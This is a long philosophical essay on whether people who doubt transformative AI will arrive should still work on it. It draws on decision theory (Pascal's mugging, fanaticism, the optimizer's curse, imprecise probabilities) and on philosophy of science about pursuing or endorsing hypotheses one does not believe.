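MacAskill and Taylor's advice depends on what a person has to offer. Someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point if automation comes in 2035 should focus on 2027 only if they could cut the risk by more than about 1.5 points if it comes then, before allowing for how likely each date is. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet this condition. They doubt that funders do, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a hurry, so they advise funders to plan for dates nearer 2035. For people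 who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover, they tentatively recommend planning for even later dates, such as 2045, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if automation comes later.

They write that "creating these estimates on a different day" could easily have made the early future look best. They consider the distinction between *q* and *v* more important than the estimates.

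The doubter's own credences matter more here. Let 2027 represent the early case in the earlier example and 2035 the late one. The doubter thinks late arrival is four times as likely, and a good outcome is worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much then. Early work against takeover would therefore have to reduce the risk five to six times as much as late work to be the better choice. The believer, who thinks early arrival is three times as likely, should choose early work even if it reduces the risk only half as much as late work.

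### Weighting the years by leverage

tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, proposed a way to combine probability and leverage in one distribution. Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, published the essay in June. Its starting point is when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which may be some years before or after any particular system appears. tlevin then multiplies each period's share of those decisions by a person's leverage in that period.

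The shares come from a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who roughly endorsed them.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage multiplier | Product | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The products add up to 103.3, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The multipliers swap the most and least important periods, so the years before 2029 now rank first and the years after 2036 rank last.

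The case for favouring early years is that few people are working on the problem yet, and those who are can tell which companies, techniques and politicians will matter. This supports a multiplier above 1, but not 3 in particular. tlevin got the multipliers by "crudely repurposing" the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024, and admits that they may be totally wrong. This is very weak evidence. The essay doesn't give the survey's wording or the number of respondents, and answers from 2024 may not fit a period that was already half over by the end of 2026. With multipliers of 2, 1, 1 and 1/2, the share before 2029 falls from 44% to 32%.

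The shares are no more certain. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Greenblatt reported nearly doubling his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%, and called such guesses "pretty reflectively unstable". If the share of decisions before 2029 also doubled, to 30%, and the other shares shrank proportionally, the weighted figure for that period would be 65%.

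Rough numbers can still be enough to settle some decisions. tlevin imagines someone considering a master's degree in public policy that would take up 2027 and 2028 and make them 40% more effective each year afterwards, until its benefits run out at the end of 2036. Without leverage weights, skipping the degree lets them influence 60% of the important decisions (15 + 25 + 20). Taking it is worth 1.4 × (25 + 20), or 63, so the degree is slightly better. With the weights, skipping it is worth 87 and taking it only 61. Skipping is better as long as the multiplier for the years before 2029 is at least 1.2, so it would still be the better choice even if the assumed multiplier of 3 is far too high.

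A doubter would have to replace Greenblatt's shares with their own. Suppose the doubter thinks that, if AI does prove transformative, 5% of the important decisions will come before 2029, 10% in 2029–2032, 15% in 2033–2036 and 70% later. With the same multipliers applied, the years after 2036 still have the largest share, at 37%. Because these shares always add up to 100%, however unlikely transformative AI is, they can help someone choose between AI projects but not decide whether to work on AI at all.

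### Reasons to aim early or late

Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists four reasons to focus on earlier arrival than one's probabilities alone suggest, and five to focus on later arrival.

If transformative AI arrives early, fewer people will have had the chance to help, and it is easier to predict how someone will build it. A person who wrongly plans for early arrival also has time to make a new plan, while a person who wrongly plans for late arrival may not. People who think disaster is unlikely have another reason to focus on early arrival if most of the disasters they can imagine would follow a sudden early arrival.

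One reason to plan for transformative AI arriving later is that many people in the field are young and will have more influence in ten years. Some work, such as building a movement or negotiating certain treaties, has to happen in stages and can't be rushed. A later American government may be more willing to regulate AI than Trump's, and the best futures may require more time to prepare. Delaney's other reason applies to people who think disaster is very likely. They may expect that if humanity survives, it will have had more time, so they should plan for the futures where AI arrives later.

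The reasons about disaster support opposite conclusions but rest on the same mathematics. Delaney refers to a logistic model of success, in which effort makes the most difference when the odds are even and little when success is almost certain or almost impossible. The effect of a little extra effort is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the current chance of success. This is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.05 when *s* is either 5% or 95%. An optimist might put the chance of success at 60% if AI comes early and 95% if it comes late, and should focus on early arrival. A pessimist with 1% and 30% should focus on late arrival. To apply this, a doubter needs a view on how dangerous transformative AI would be, which is a separate question from whether it will come.

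Delaney is unsure how the reasons balance, but leans towards planning for the 30th percentile, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that transformative AI will have arrived. A doubter who gives it only a 10% chance of arriving has no such date. They would have to assume that it arrives and take the 30th percentile of the possible dates on that assumption. For the doubter with the 20/80 split, that date falls in the late case. Delaney adds that people with the same credences should still specialise. Someone already working at a leading AI company should focus on very early arrival, and someone still at school on later arrival.

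Ord distinguishes hedging against early arrival from betting on it. The world is least prepared for transformative AI that comes soon, so he thinks it makes sense to shift more effort towards that case than its probability alone would justify. He strongly recommends this to governments, academics and civil society. But he thinks the people who already work on making AI go well are hedging strongly, and may even be actively betting on early arrival. He isn't sure, because nobody has a full list of what they are doing.

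A doubter who spends a career preparing for transformative AI to arrive in 2028 is betting that career on an outcome they think improbable, but they are also part of humanity's hedge against a neglected risk. Whether another such person is needed depends on how many there already are. If Ord is right about the AI safety community, a doubter who joins it may do more good by preparing for late arrival.

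If transformative AI arrives late, it calls for different preparation because the world will have changed. Ord points out that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote. By 2035 other companies may lead, and American export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry. People who warned about AI may have lost credibility after years without a transformation. Ord would therefore put less effort into plans that depend on the details of today's world, and spend less time on the daily news about who is ahead. If someone's best project would take five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that about half the time it will still be their best project after they account for the chance that transformative AI arrives first.

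A student's choice between starting work now and studying for longer shows how large the advantage of waiting can be. Suppose that rushing into AI safety research would achieve 5 units of good if AI comes early and 2 if it comes later. Staying at university and building deeper skills would achieve nothing if AI comes early but 50 units if it comes later. At even odds, the expected value is 3.5 units for rushing and 25 for studying. Studying is still better, by 10 units to 4.4, for a student who is 80% sure that AI is coming early. Rushing is better only if the student is more than about 91% (48/53) sure of that.

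In tlevin's example, by contrast, the person should skip the degree, because it makes them only 1.4 times as effective. The student's extra years of study make the student 25 times as effective in the later case. If studying achieved 10 units instead of 50, the student's threshold would fall from 91% to about 62%. Few people can estimate their gain from further study to within a factor of five, so the student should not rely much on the 91% figure.

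### Convenient assumptions

Planning for an unlikely future can become a way of ignoring the likely ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks AI will very probably kill everyone, warned against this in a 2022 post. The post, whose title was meant as an April Fool's joke, recommended that humanity try to "die with dignity". Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply from the same month, quotes Yudkowsky as wanting people to keep "mentally living in the world you think is reality" and discusses his warning against planning inside "comfortable improbabilities".

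Suppose a researcher can't see how anyone could make advanced AI safe. To keep working, they assume that progress will be slow, then that governments will cooperate, and then that the leading company will adopt their method. If they give each assumption a 30% chance and the three are independent, there is only a 2.7% chance that all three hold. If any of them fails, the plan is useless, even though none seemed absurd when the researcher assumed it.

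Assumptions like these may support each other, since slow progress would give governments more time to cooperate. The researcher still has to multiply their probabilities. If the first assumption has a 30% chance, the second a 60% chance given the first, and the third a 60% chance given the first two, the plan has a 10.8% chance of applying.

One commenter on Ladish's essay recalled Yudkowsky saying that a person can make this kind of assumption about once without it being a bad idea. That rule of thumb is useful, but the number of assumptions matters less than their combined probability. Three independent assumptions that are each 90% likely have a 73% chance of all being true, which is far better than one assumption that is 5% likely.

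A doubter who works on transformative AI is making one large assumption, that it will come. This bet is compatible with Yudkowsky's warning if they continue to think transformative AI unlikely and the work is valuable enough to make up for the low odds. The warning applies when they add further assumptions without accounting for how much each one lowers the odds. For example, a doubter with a 10% credence in transformative AI might design a law that helps only if it comes soon and by present methods, which lowers the probability to 2%. If the law has a 1 in 10 chance of passing, the plan has a 1 in 500 chance of mattering. That could still be worth it, but a doubter who justified the work by the original 10% has overestimated its value by a factor of 50.

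It also matters why someone makes an assumption. Because the stakes would be high, a doubter might assume for planning purposes that transformative AI will come, which helps them choose where to look for important work. If they then assume that it will come in exactly the form their own research deals with, they are protecting that research. The two assumptions can feel the same to the person making them, and a researcher who wants a job at an AI organisation has a motive to confuse them.

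Ladish defends some bets on long odds. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a losing player works out which cards could still save them and plays as if they will draw one. Ladish thinks it is similarly legitimate to work on one part of a plan while doubting that the other parts will succeed, as long as the plan needs that part. If a plan has three necessary parts, each with a 30% chance of success, raising one to 40% raises the plan's chance of success from 2.7% to 3.6%. That still helps, but much less than the ten-point gain if the other two parts were certain.

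The commenters' main objection was that people planning for AI don't know all the ways things could go well, whereas a card player knows what is in the deck. A plan that would be reasonable if there were only one way might ruin others that the planner never noticed. One commenter added that if the best hope is that the situation is less bad than it looks, ordinary good play is almost always better than staking everything on a particular card.

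A doubter has a similar problem, because the 2% and the 8% cover only the ways of being wrong that they have thought of, and transformative AI might come in some other way. This favours work that doesn't require a detailed picture of how it will arrive, such as training researchers, over work that does, such as writing a law for one kind of system.

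## Decision theory: small probabilities and unreliable estimates

The conditional bet succeeds only if transformative AI comes and the doubter's work changes how it goes. Even if transformative AI has a 10% chance of coming, the chance that both happen may be tiny. Expected value still favours the bet if the stakes are high enough, but some philosophers think such recommendations show that expected value is the wrong guide.

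### Pascal's mugging

In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger claims to have magical powers and offers to repay Blaise Pascal for his wallet with extra days of happy life. This Pascal maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on the value of happy days. He thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has such powers and would use them to keep any promise, however generous. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days, which gives Pascal an expected return of 100 days, so he hands over the wallet.

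Pascal should perhaps have heard the promise before naming a probability. Earlier in the dialogue, he gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of repaying the money tenfold, but a much lower chance of repaying it 2,000-fold. If his credence always fell at least as fast as the promise grew, a bigger promise would never make the deal better. *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging*, a survey of proposed solutions, reports a related suggestion from Robin Hanson that very few people can ever decide the fate of a vast number of others, so anyone who seems to be in that position should start by thinking it very unlikely.

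This works against a stranger who offers only their word. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugger in a pub who claims no magical powers. This mugger asks for a pint of beer and appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and realistic credences about how everyday actions might affect it. Many arguments for working on AI safety also appeal to the size of the future, so a doubter can't dismiss the problem as fantasy.

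### Fifty thousand trades

It is easier to say that Pascal should keep his wallet than to find an acceptable principle that lets him. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why with another story. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving 10 years. He then offers a ticket for 100 years, and so on, with each trade multiplying the years by ten and lowering the probability only slightly, to 99.9% of what it was.

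| Trades made | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 2,301 | 10^2,301 | 10% |
| 18,411 | 10^18,411 | 1 in 100 million |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 1 in 5 × 10^21 |

Someone who accepts every trade will almost certainly die that night. Yet if each ticket is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first, as long as "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C). Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value risky prospects must be reckless, be timid, or give up transitivity. Under a reckless theory, an arbitrarily tiny chance of a big enough good is better than a guaranteed smaller one. Under a timid theory, there is a point at which a slightly lower probability is not worth accepting, however much larger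 the prize.

The obvious way to be timid is to say that value has a ceiling, but this makes the value of helping people depend on how much good already exists elsewhere. If enough happy lives had existed in remote galaxies long ago, the world would already be near the ceiling, and greatly improving the lives of everyone in extreme poverty would be worth almost nothing. A ceiling also leads to odd choices in ordinary gambles. Suppose that 10 billion happy years come very close to the ceiling, and a timid person must choose between two bets on a coin toss. The first gives 10 billion happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. The timid person might prefer the first.

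Recklessness also has problems. A reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any certain finite good. They must also give up at least one very plausible principle about when one gamble is better than another. For example, they may have to accept that a gamble can be better than every one of its possible results.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues for accepting roughly what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Fanaticism is the view that, for any certain good and any probability above zero, a gamble with that probability of winning a large enough finite prize is better than the certain good. Wilkinson admits that this is counterintuitive, but thinks people's intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. In one study, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.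 In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

One of Wilkinson's arguments supposes that fanaticism is false. There might then be some number of people, say 1,000, such that saving them for certain is at least as good as a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number, however large. If a large enough prize makes such a gamble better than saving one person for certain, then multiplying the number of people in both options by 1,000 makes the gamble no longer better, although only the scale has changed. If no prize is large enough, then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there are two probabilities, as close together as one likes, where the higher chance of a trivial good is at least as good as the lower chance of an astronomical one. Wilkinson finds both results more absurd than fanaticism.

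A doubter doesn't have to settle this, because the theorems are about probabilities that shrink without limit and prizes that grow without limit. Someone who refuses to bet on a one-in-a-trillion chance can still bet on a one-in-a-thousand chance. A ceiling on value wouldn't rule out bets on improbable hypotheses either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that its happy past was fabricated. If the past really was happy, the world is already near the ceiling and further benefits add almost nothing. A timid person might therefore make a stranger conditional bet than preparing for transformative AI, preferring to help a few people only if the past was fabricated over helping everyone if it wasn't.

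### Ignoring small probabilities

Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) answers the mugger more simply, by treating very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake. The usual defence of expected value is that someone who makes the same bet many times will, on average, get close to its expected value. Monton replies that people live only once and can't repeat a long shot often enough to count on that average.

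Wilkinson accepts that this has some force for choices about one's own life. But many people make moral choices, and if they all maximise expected value, some of their long shots will succeed. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* argues similarly that all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximise expected value every time if they thought about a long series of decisions.

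This reply fits bets on transformative AI badly because they all fail if transformative AI never comes, whether one researcher prepared for it or ten thousand did. More researchers can improve the chance that the preparations work, but the chance that anyone needs them stays at 10%. The results average out only across people who bet on different things, such as preventing pandemics and nuclear war, so a movement that put everything into AI would lose that protection.

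Ignoring small probabilities requires a threshold. Kaj Sotala's *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests ignoring an event if a person should expect it to happen less than once in their lifetime. But a homeowner with a 1-in-400 chance of a fire each year should expect only 0.15 fires in 60 years, and under this rule would have to cancel their insurance. Sotala also considers lower thresholds for people who dislike risk, which would justify keeping the insurance but make the threshold depend on personal preference.

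A fixed threshold also gives different answers when people describe the same risk differently. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out that a 1-in-100 risk per century is a risk of about 1 in 5 billion per minute. Someone who ignored any risk below one in a billion would ignore the danger every minute and never prepare for it. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a 2025 essay defending Monton's approach, replies that people should add up repeated or collective acts before deciding whether the probability is negligible. It also recommends reducing the weight of small probabilities smoothly, so that there is no sudden change at the threshold.

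These repairs handle most ordinary cases but fail for a lottery with two million equally likely prizes, each a hundred times larger than the last, where the essay's rule ignores every prize. The essay acknowledges this but suggests that no theory is likely to handle such a lottery well. A more practical problem for a doubter is whether to apply the rule to their own career alone or to the work of the whole field.

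### One researcher's chance

Suppose a doubter thinks transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving. They think that if it arrives, it may cause a disaster that kills everyone, and that their career has a 1 in 10 million chance of averting that disaster. The overall chance that their work averts the disaster is then 1 in 100 million.

That figure is realistic. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill report that even quite conservative estimates imply that $1 billion of AI safety spending reduces the risk by around 1 in 100,000. If a 40-year career costs $4 million and achieves as much per dollar, it reduces the risk by 1 in 25 million. Other estimates are much higher, and a doubter who thinks they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the difference if transformative AI comes has no reason to worry about Pascal-style objections.

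*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests that nobody should invoke Pascal's mugging against probabilities of one in a million or more. It calls this threshold very conservative and allows that smaller probabilities might be fine too. *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* reports that Christian Tarsney sets the threshold below which people may ignore a long shot at around one in a billion, because the value of the world is already so uncertain for reasons beyond their control. One in 100 million falls between these two thresholds.

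The career's low expected value may be a bigger obstacle for this doubter. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 100 million chance of saving them all is worth 80 lives in expectation. If malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, the $4 million that the career costs would save 1,000. Counting only people alive now, the doubter should fund the nets, even if acting on small probabilities is reasonable. The AI career would be better only if its overall chance of averting the disaster exceeded 1 in 8 million.

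Counting future people reverses the answer. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* takes 10^24 future beings as Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, which would make the career worth 10^16 lives. The researcher's own chance then hardly affects the comparison, because it could be a trillion times smaller and the AI career would still save more lives than the nets. The essay's example is a grant to a hopeless researcher who reduces the risk by 1 in 10^20. A plain expected-value calculation still favors the grant over nets, but the essay's author would happily ignore the chance and buy the nets.

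Doubters can check their own reasoning by asking whether the work would still look worthwhile if their influence were a million times smaller. If so, their case depends on the size of the future, and they should worry about fanaticism. Otherwise, they are making an ordinary judgement about whether they can help enough.

### Voters, pilots and asteroid hunters

People often act on tiny chances without anyone calling them fanatics. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* puts the chance that one vote decides an election at between 1/N and 10/N, where N is the number of voters. With 100 million voters, the chance could be 1 in 10 million if the race is expected to be close, and 1 in 100 million, the same as the doubter's, if it is less close. If the better government would make 300 million people $1,000 better off each, a vote at the longer odds is worth $3,000 to the public in expectation,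 which makes voting a good use of an hour.

The essay also mentions airline pilots, who practise for engine failures they will probably never see. It discusses people who search for asteroids, though the chance of a planet-killing collision is only 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million per century. Asteroid hunters resemble the doubter most closely, since they spend their careers preparing for an event they don't expect.

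*Some thoughts on fanaticism* objects to comparisons of this sort. Greaves and MacAskill had used seatbelts and bicycle helmets, but these take almost no effort to put on, whereas a fanatic would sacrifice any amount. The same objection applies to voting. An hour at the polling station has the same chance of success as the doubter's 80,000-hour career, so the career does as much good per hour only if its success is worth 80,000 times as much as the voter's. That would be $24 quadrillion, or $3 million for each person alive. Many people would value a life that highly, so the career can pass this test. But it also has to do more good than saving 1,000 lives with malaria nets, whereas a voter's hour usually has no very valuable alternative use.

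Elections also differ in that all the votes together certainly decide the result, even though one vote almost never does. If ten thousand researchers each have a 1 in 10 million chance should transformative AI come, and their chances add up, together they have a 1 in 1,000 chance in that case, and 1 in 10,000 after allowing for the possibility that it never comes. That is well above a threshold of one in a million. But a commenter on *Some thoughts on fanaticism* doubted that individuals are entitled to count the group's chance as their own. A driver who skips the seatbelt today will probably use the same excuse tomorrow, so today's choice affects a lifetime of risk. One researcher's choice has much less influence on what other researchers do.

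The evidence for the odds differs as well. A commenter on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* proposed that no probability is too small to act on if it rests on solid evidence, such as astronomical observations or a well-understood model of elections. Probabilities that people have more or less made up, like the doubter's 1 in 10 million, are suspect because they could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

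### The optimizer's curse

When people use made-up numbers to choose the project with the highest estimate, they tend to choose one whose value is overestimated. Suppose a funder compares 20 projects, each worth 1 unit. None of the estimates is biased, but each has a random error with a standard deviation (a measure of its typical size) of 3 units. The highest of the 20 will be about 6.6 on average, so the funder expects 6.6 units and gets 1. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It affects rough estimates most, because they vary more and so come top more often. Estimates for AI projects are rougher than those for malaria projects, so someone comparing the two should expect the highest figure to belong to an AI project, even if both kinds are equally good.

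Karnofsky argued in 2011 that people should correct for this by combining each estimate with a prior, which is what they would have expected of such a project before seeing the estimate. Suppose that projects of some kind are worth 1 unit on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and that a new estimate of 10 has an error with a standard deviation of 3. If both follow the normal bell curve, the best guess is

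1 + (10 − 1) × 1² / (1² + 3²) = 1.9.

The estimate is ten times the average but so unreliable that it should move the best guess by only 0.9. If its error were 1, the best guess would be 5.5.

A larger estimate can even lower the best guess. If the error stays at 30% of the estimate, an estimate of 100 has an error of 30, and the best guess falls to 1.11. This gives Pascal a reason to refuse the mugger without ignoring any probability, since estimates of extremely large payoffs are also extremely unreliable. Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue. A friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his expected values, and the two discuss how far that would protect him.

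The same correction can change whether a doubter should bet on transformative AI. In the original malaria example, the AI project was worth 100 units if transformative AI came, and the break-even probability was 9.5%. Suppose that this 100 is a rough estimate with an error of 30, and that AI projects are worth 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. These are the figures from the last example multiplied by ten, so the best guess of the project's value is 19. If the malaria figures are reliable enough to need no correction, the break-even probability rises to about 42%. The doubter with a 15% credence should then refuse the bet, although the original figures favoured taking it.

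However, assuming a bell curve builds in most of this conclusion, because it places a project ten times better than average nine standard deviations out, making such a project practically impossible. Suppose instead that 1 in 100 AI projects is worth 100 units and the rest are as before. A project estimated at 100 units then has a 38% chance of being one of the exceptional ones. The best guess of its value rises to about 50 units, and the break-even probability falls to about 18%. So the doubter's decision depends on how often outstanding projects occur, which nobody knows.

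The optimizer's curse is a good reason to shrink a rough estimate, but not to throw it away. In the discussion of *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, the author replied to the comment about made-up probabilities that someone who finds AI risk outlandish can reasonably cut the estimates, perhaps by orders of magnitude, but should then take the reduced figure at face value.

### When no number seems justified

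Some doubters would say there is no sound estimate to shrink. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that a sound probability must come from either a reference class of similar past events, as when insurers estimate the risk of car accidents, or a precise model, as in poker. In their view, AI risk has neither, so the published figures are only personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. They add that the consequences of each policy are too uncertain for people even to be sure which policies do good.

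Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the estimates are unreliable, but it is hard to avoid probabilities altogether. They say they haven't tried to quantify any, yet they present their own forecast as the median outcome, which is a statement about probability. They also rely on electricity and the internet as precedents, which is a choice of reference class. They argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That is a serious objection to some AI laws, but it doesn't apply to researchers choosing their own jobs, because that choice doesn't restrict anyone else's freedom.

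Other doubters decline to give a probability. They have looked at the arguments for rapid transformation, perhaps checked them against a field they know well, and found them too weak to take seriously. This differs from being 99% sure that transformative AI won't come, and is probably closer to how most people treat strange claims. But these doubters still have to decide what to work on. If one of them turns down the AI job in the original malaria example because of these doubts, they are acting as someone with a credence below 9.5% would.

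A person who is unsure of a probability can give a range instead of a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists such imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to expected utility theory. Suppose a doubter can say only that the chance of transformative AI is between 1% and 20%. The expected values in the same malaria example are then as follows.

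| Project | If the chance is 1% | If the chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| AI project | 1 | 20 |
| Malaria research | 9.95 | 9 |

Neither project is better across the whole range. A cautious rule, which compares the projects by their lowest expected values, favours malaria research by 9 to 1. A permissive rule allows any project that is best for some probability in the range, so the doubter may choose either. Philosophers disagree about which rule is right. If the range were 12% to 30%, the AI project would be better throughout, and the vagueness of the probability would not affect the choice. But the value of the AI project is also vague, and the break-even probability depends so heavily on that value that it could be above or below almost any doubter's credence.

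Not knowing whether the work helps or harms is a worse problem. In a 2016 paper on cluelessness, Greaves distinguished a harmless form of this ignorance from a troubling one. In the harmless form, the possibilities cancel out. Helping someone across a road might lead, through a long chain of accidents, to the birth of a tyrant, but so might not helping them, and there is no reason to think either is more likely. Some replies to Pascal's mugging use the same reasoning, because the mugger might equally well reward people who refuse to pay.

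The troubling cases are those with real reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them. AI safety research may prevent a disaster, but it may also speed up the development of AI products by making them more reliable. Each effect has a specific cause, and there is no reason to think the two are equal in size. A doubter who can't tell which is larger doesn't know whether *a*, the value of the AI project if transformative AI comes, is positive.

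People also leave out possibilities they have never thought of, a problem philosophers call unawareness. Someone planning AI safety research in 1990 might have studied the hand-written logical rules that many programs then used, and learned little that applies to today's language models. A planner can add "something else" to the list of scenarios and give it a probability, but can't say what each project would be worth in it. Assuming that the unknown scenarios favour neither project treats ignorance as evidence of balance, which is the mistake Greaves warned against.

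None of this gives a doubter a reason to prefer malaria research. Saving children's lives changes how large future populations are, how countries develop and what people invent, and nobody knows whether the effects over centuries are good. A doubter who tries to count such effects will be just as clueless about malaria as about AI. A doubter who leaves them out can choose malaria research for the deaths it foreseeably prevents, but must then judge the AI project by its foreseeable effects too, without crediting it with 10^24 future lives.

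## Philosophy of science: working on a hypothesis one does not believe

A doubter who takes the bet has to spend years on questions that matter only if their doubt is mistaken, reasoning from premises they think false and writing papers that readers may mistake for predictions. Scientists have been in a similar position. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, recalls that in the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force could move the continents. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift, which turned out to be right. Du Toit championed the theory, but a geologist who thought it probably false could have done much of the same work.

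### Pursuit and acceptance

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Scientists accept a theory when they treat it as if it were true, and pursue it when they work on extending it and fixing its faults. Laudan thought scientists should accept whichever theory has solved the most important problems so far, but may pursue one that has solved fewer if it is improving faster than its rivals. A chemist could therefore rely on an older theory in the laboratory while spending most of the week developing a newer one.

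Laudan's test is only partly useful to the doubter. AI has improved quickly, which by this test is a reason to work on building it. But researchers who study how to prepare for AI have few solved problems to count, because hardly anyone can check their answers yet. The test also leaves out the stakes, which are the doubter's main reason for doing the work. *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (Von Eckardt, 1990) raises other criticisms with cognitive science in mind, which was also a young field whose promise people disputed.

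Kitcher objected that separating belief from pursuit doesn't explain why anyone should pursue the less likely theory. A scientist who wants true beliefs seems to have reason to work on the likelier theory as well as believe it, since work on a false theory tends to produce more falsehoods. He thought that working on the less likely theory begins to look rational only when one considers what other scientists are doing. The doubter can also answer that they are trying to be useful if the hypothesis is true, whether or not their work helps anyone find out if it is.

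L. Jonathan Cohen drew a related distinction in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). To believe something, for Cohen, is to be disposed to feel that it is true when one considers it. To accept it is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise in some context. People can't usually believe at will, but they can accept at will. A defence lawyer can accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of the trial while privately believing the client guilty. (Laudan used "accept" for a more general commitment. From here on, the word has Cohen's sense.)

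A doubter can do most of their daily work by accepting the hypothesis without believing it. If their task is to plan how a government should respond when AI automates research, they can take the automation as given. They should stop accepting the hypothesis when they decide how to invest their savings or whether to renew their contract. Whether to work on transformative AI depends on how likely it is, so assuming that it will come would ignore the probability they need to consider.

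### Endorsement

Some researchers go further and argue for theories they don't believe. Fleisher, in *Rational Endorsement* (2018), describes an imaginary entomologist called Ellie who studies a brightly coloured moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic. Ellie also finds this more likely, but few people are studying the rival theory that moths use the colours to signal to each other, so she takes it up. She defends it in print and sometimes asserts that it is true, though outside work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

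Fleisher calls Ellie's attitude endorsement. A researcher who endorses a claim, within a particular field,

- is disposed to assert it,
- takes herself to be obliged to defend it,
- uses it as a premise,
- plans her research partly around it,
- stays committed to it through setbacks,
- does not know it to be false, and
- aims to help inquiry go well.

Fleisher first presented these conditions as necessary, but in *A Defense of Endorsement* he treats them as typical of endorsement. Someone can endorse a claim they think is more likely false than true, but on Fleisher's view they could not rationally believe it.

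Evidence for a theory is one reason to endorse it, but so is anything else that makes working on it good for inquiry. For example, the theory might be easy to test, neglected, or well suited to the researcher's equipment. Fleisher excludes reasons that the field itself wouldn't recognise. A good sandwich shop next to one theory's laboratory is no reason to endorse that theory, even though a well-fed researcher may think better. A high salary at an AI organisation would presumably be excluded for the same reason.

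This account suits Ellie better than it suits most doubters. Ellie's work helps people find out what the colours are for, whereas someone who writes emergency plans for transformative AI is not testing whether it will come. Their main reason for the work is practical, namely how much good the plans would do. By Fleisher's standards, then, a doubter may have an excellent reason to write the plans and little reason to endorse the claim that transformative AI is coming. But they don't have to endorse that claim, only to defend claims about what would happen, or what would help, if it came.

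The commitment Fleisher asks for could also keep a doubter in the bet too long. In his formal version, endorsing a theory raises the value of continuing to endorse it by enough to outweigh a significant fall in the theory's probability. This keeps researchers from dropping demanding work at the first objection, which may turn out to be mistaken. But a doubter whose break-even probability is 9.5%, and whose credence falls from 15% to 5%, should look for other work unless they would lose a lot by changing jobs. Fleisher's limits on endorsement allow for this. He thinks people should follow their beliefs and credences when they bet, do engineering or advise on public policy, and choosing a career is more like betting than like defending a theory at a conference.

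### Setting disagreement aside

*Philosophy Without Belief* (Barnett, 2019) discusses the kind of doubt people have when they doubt a claim mainly because others they respect reject it. Barnett assumes that disagreement among philosophers often makes it irrational for them to believe their controversial views, and asks how they can still hold those views sincerely. He answers that they should set aside whether other people agree, and hold whichever view the remaining arguments seem to them to support. He calls this attitude a disagreement-insulated inclination.

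Barnett illustrates the benefit with a team of five who vote on the answer to a logic problem. One member, Vi, is right 90% of the time and the others 75%. If everyone copies Vi, the team is right 90% of the time. If everyone votes for the answer they worked out themselves, the majority is right about 93% of the time. A member who disagrees with Vi should therefore vote for their own answer, even though they now think it is probably wrong. This works because the members make their mistakes independently. Five AI researchers who had formed their views from the same few essays would gain much less by voting separately.

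Barnett wants people to act on such views only in some settings. He imagines 50 doctors, of whom 45 favour drug X and five, including one called Holly, favour drug Y. In past disputes, the larger group has been right nine times out of ten. Holly should give her patients X but may do her research on Y, because the profession benefits if a few people study the less popular drug.

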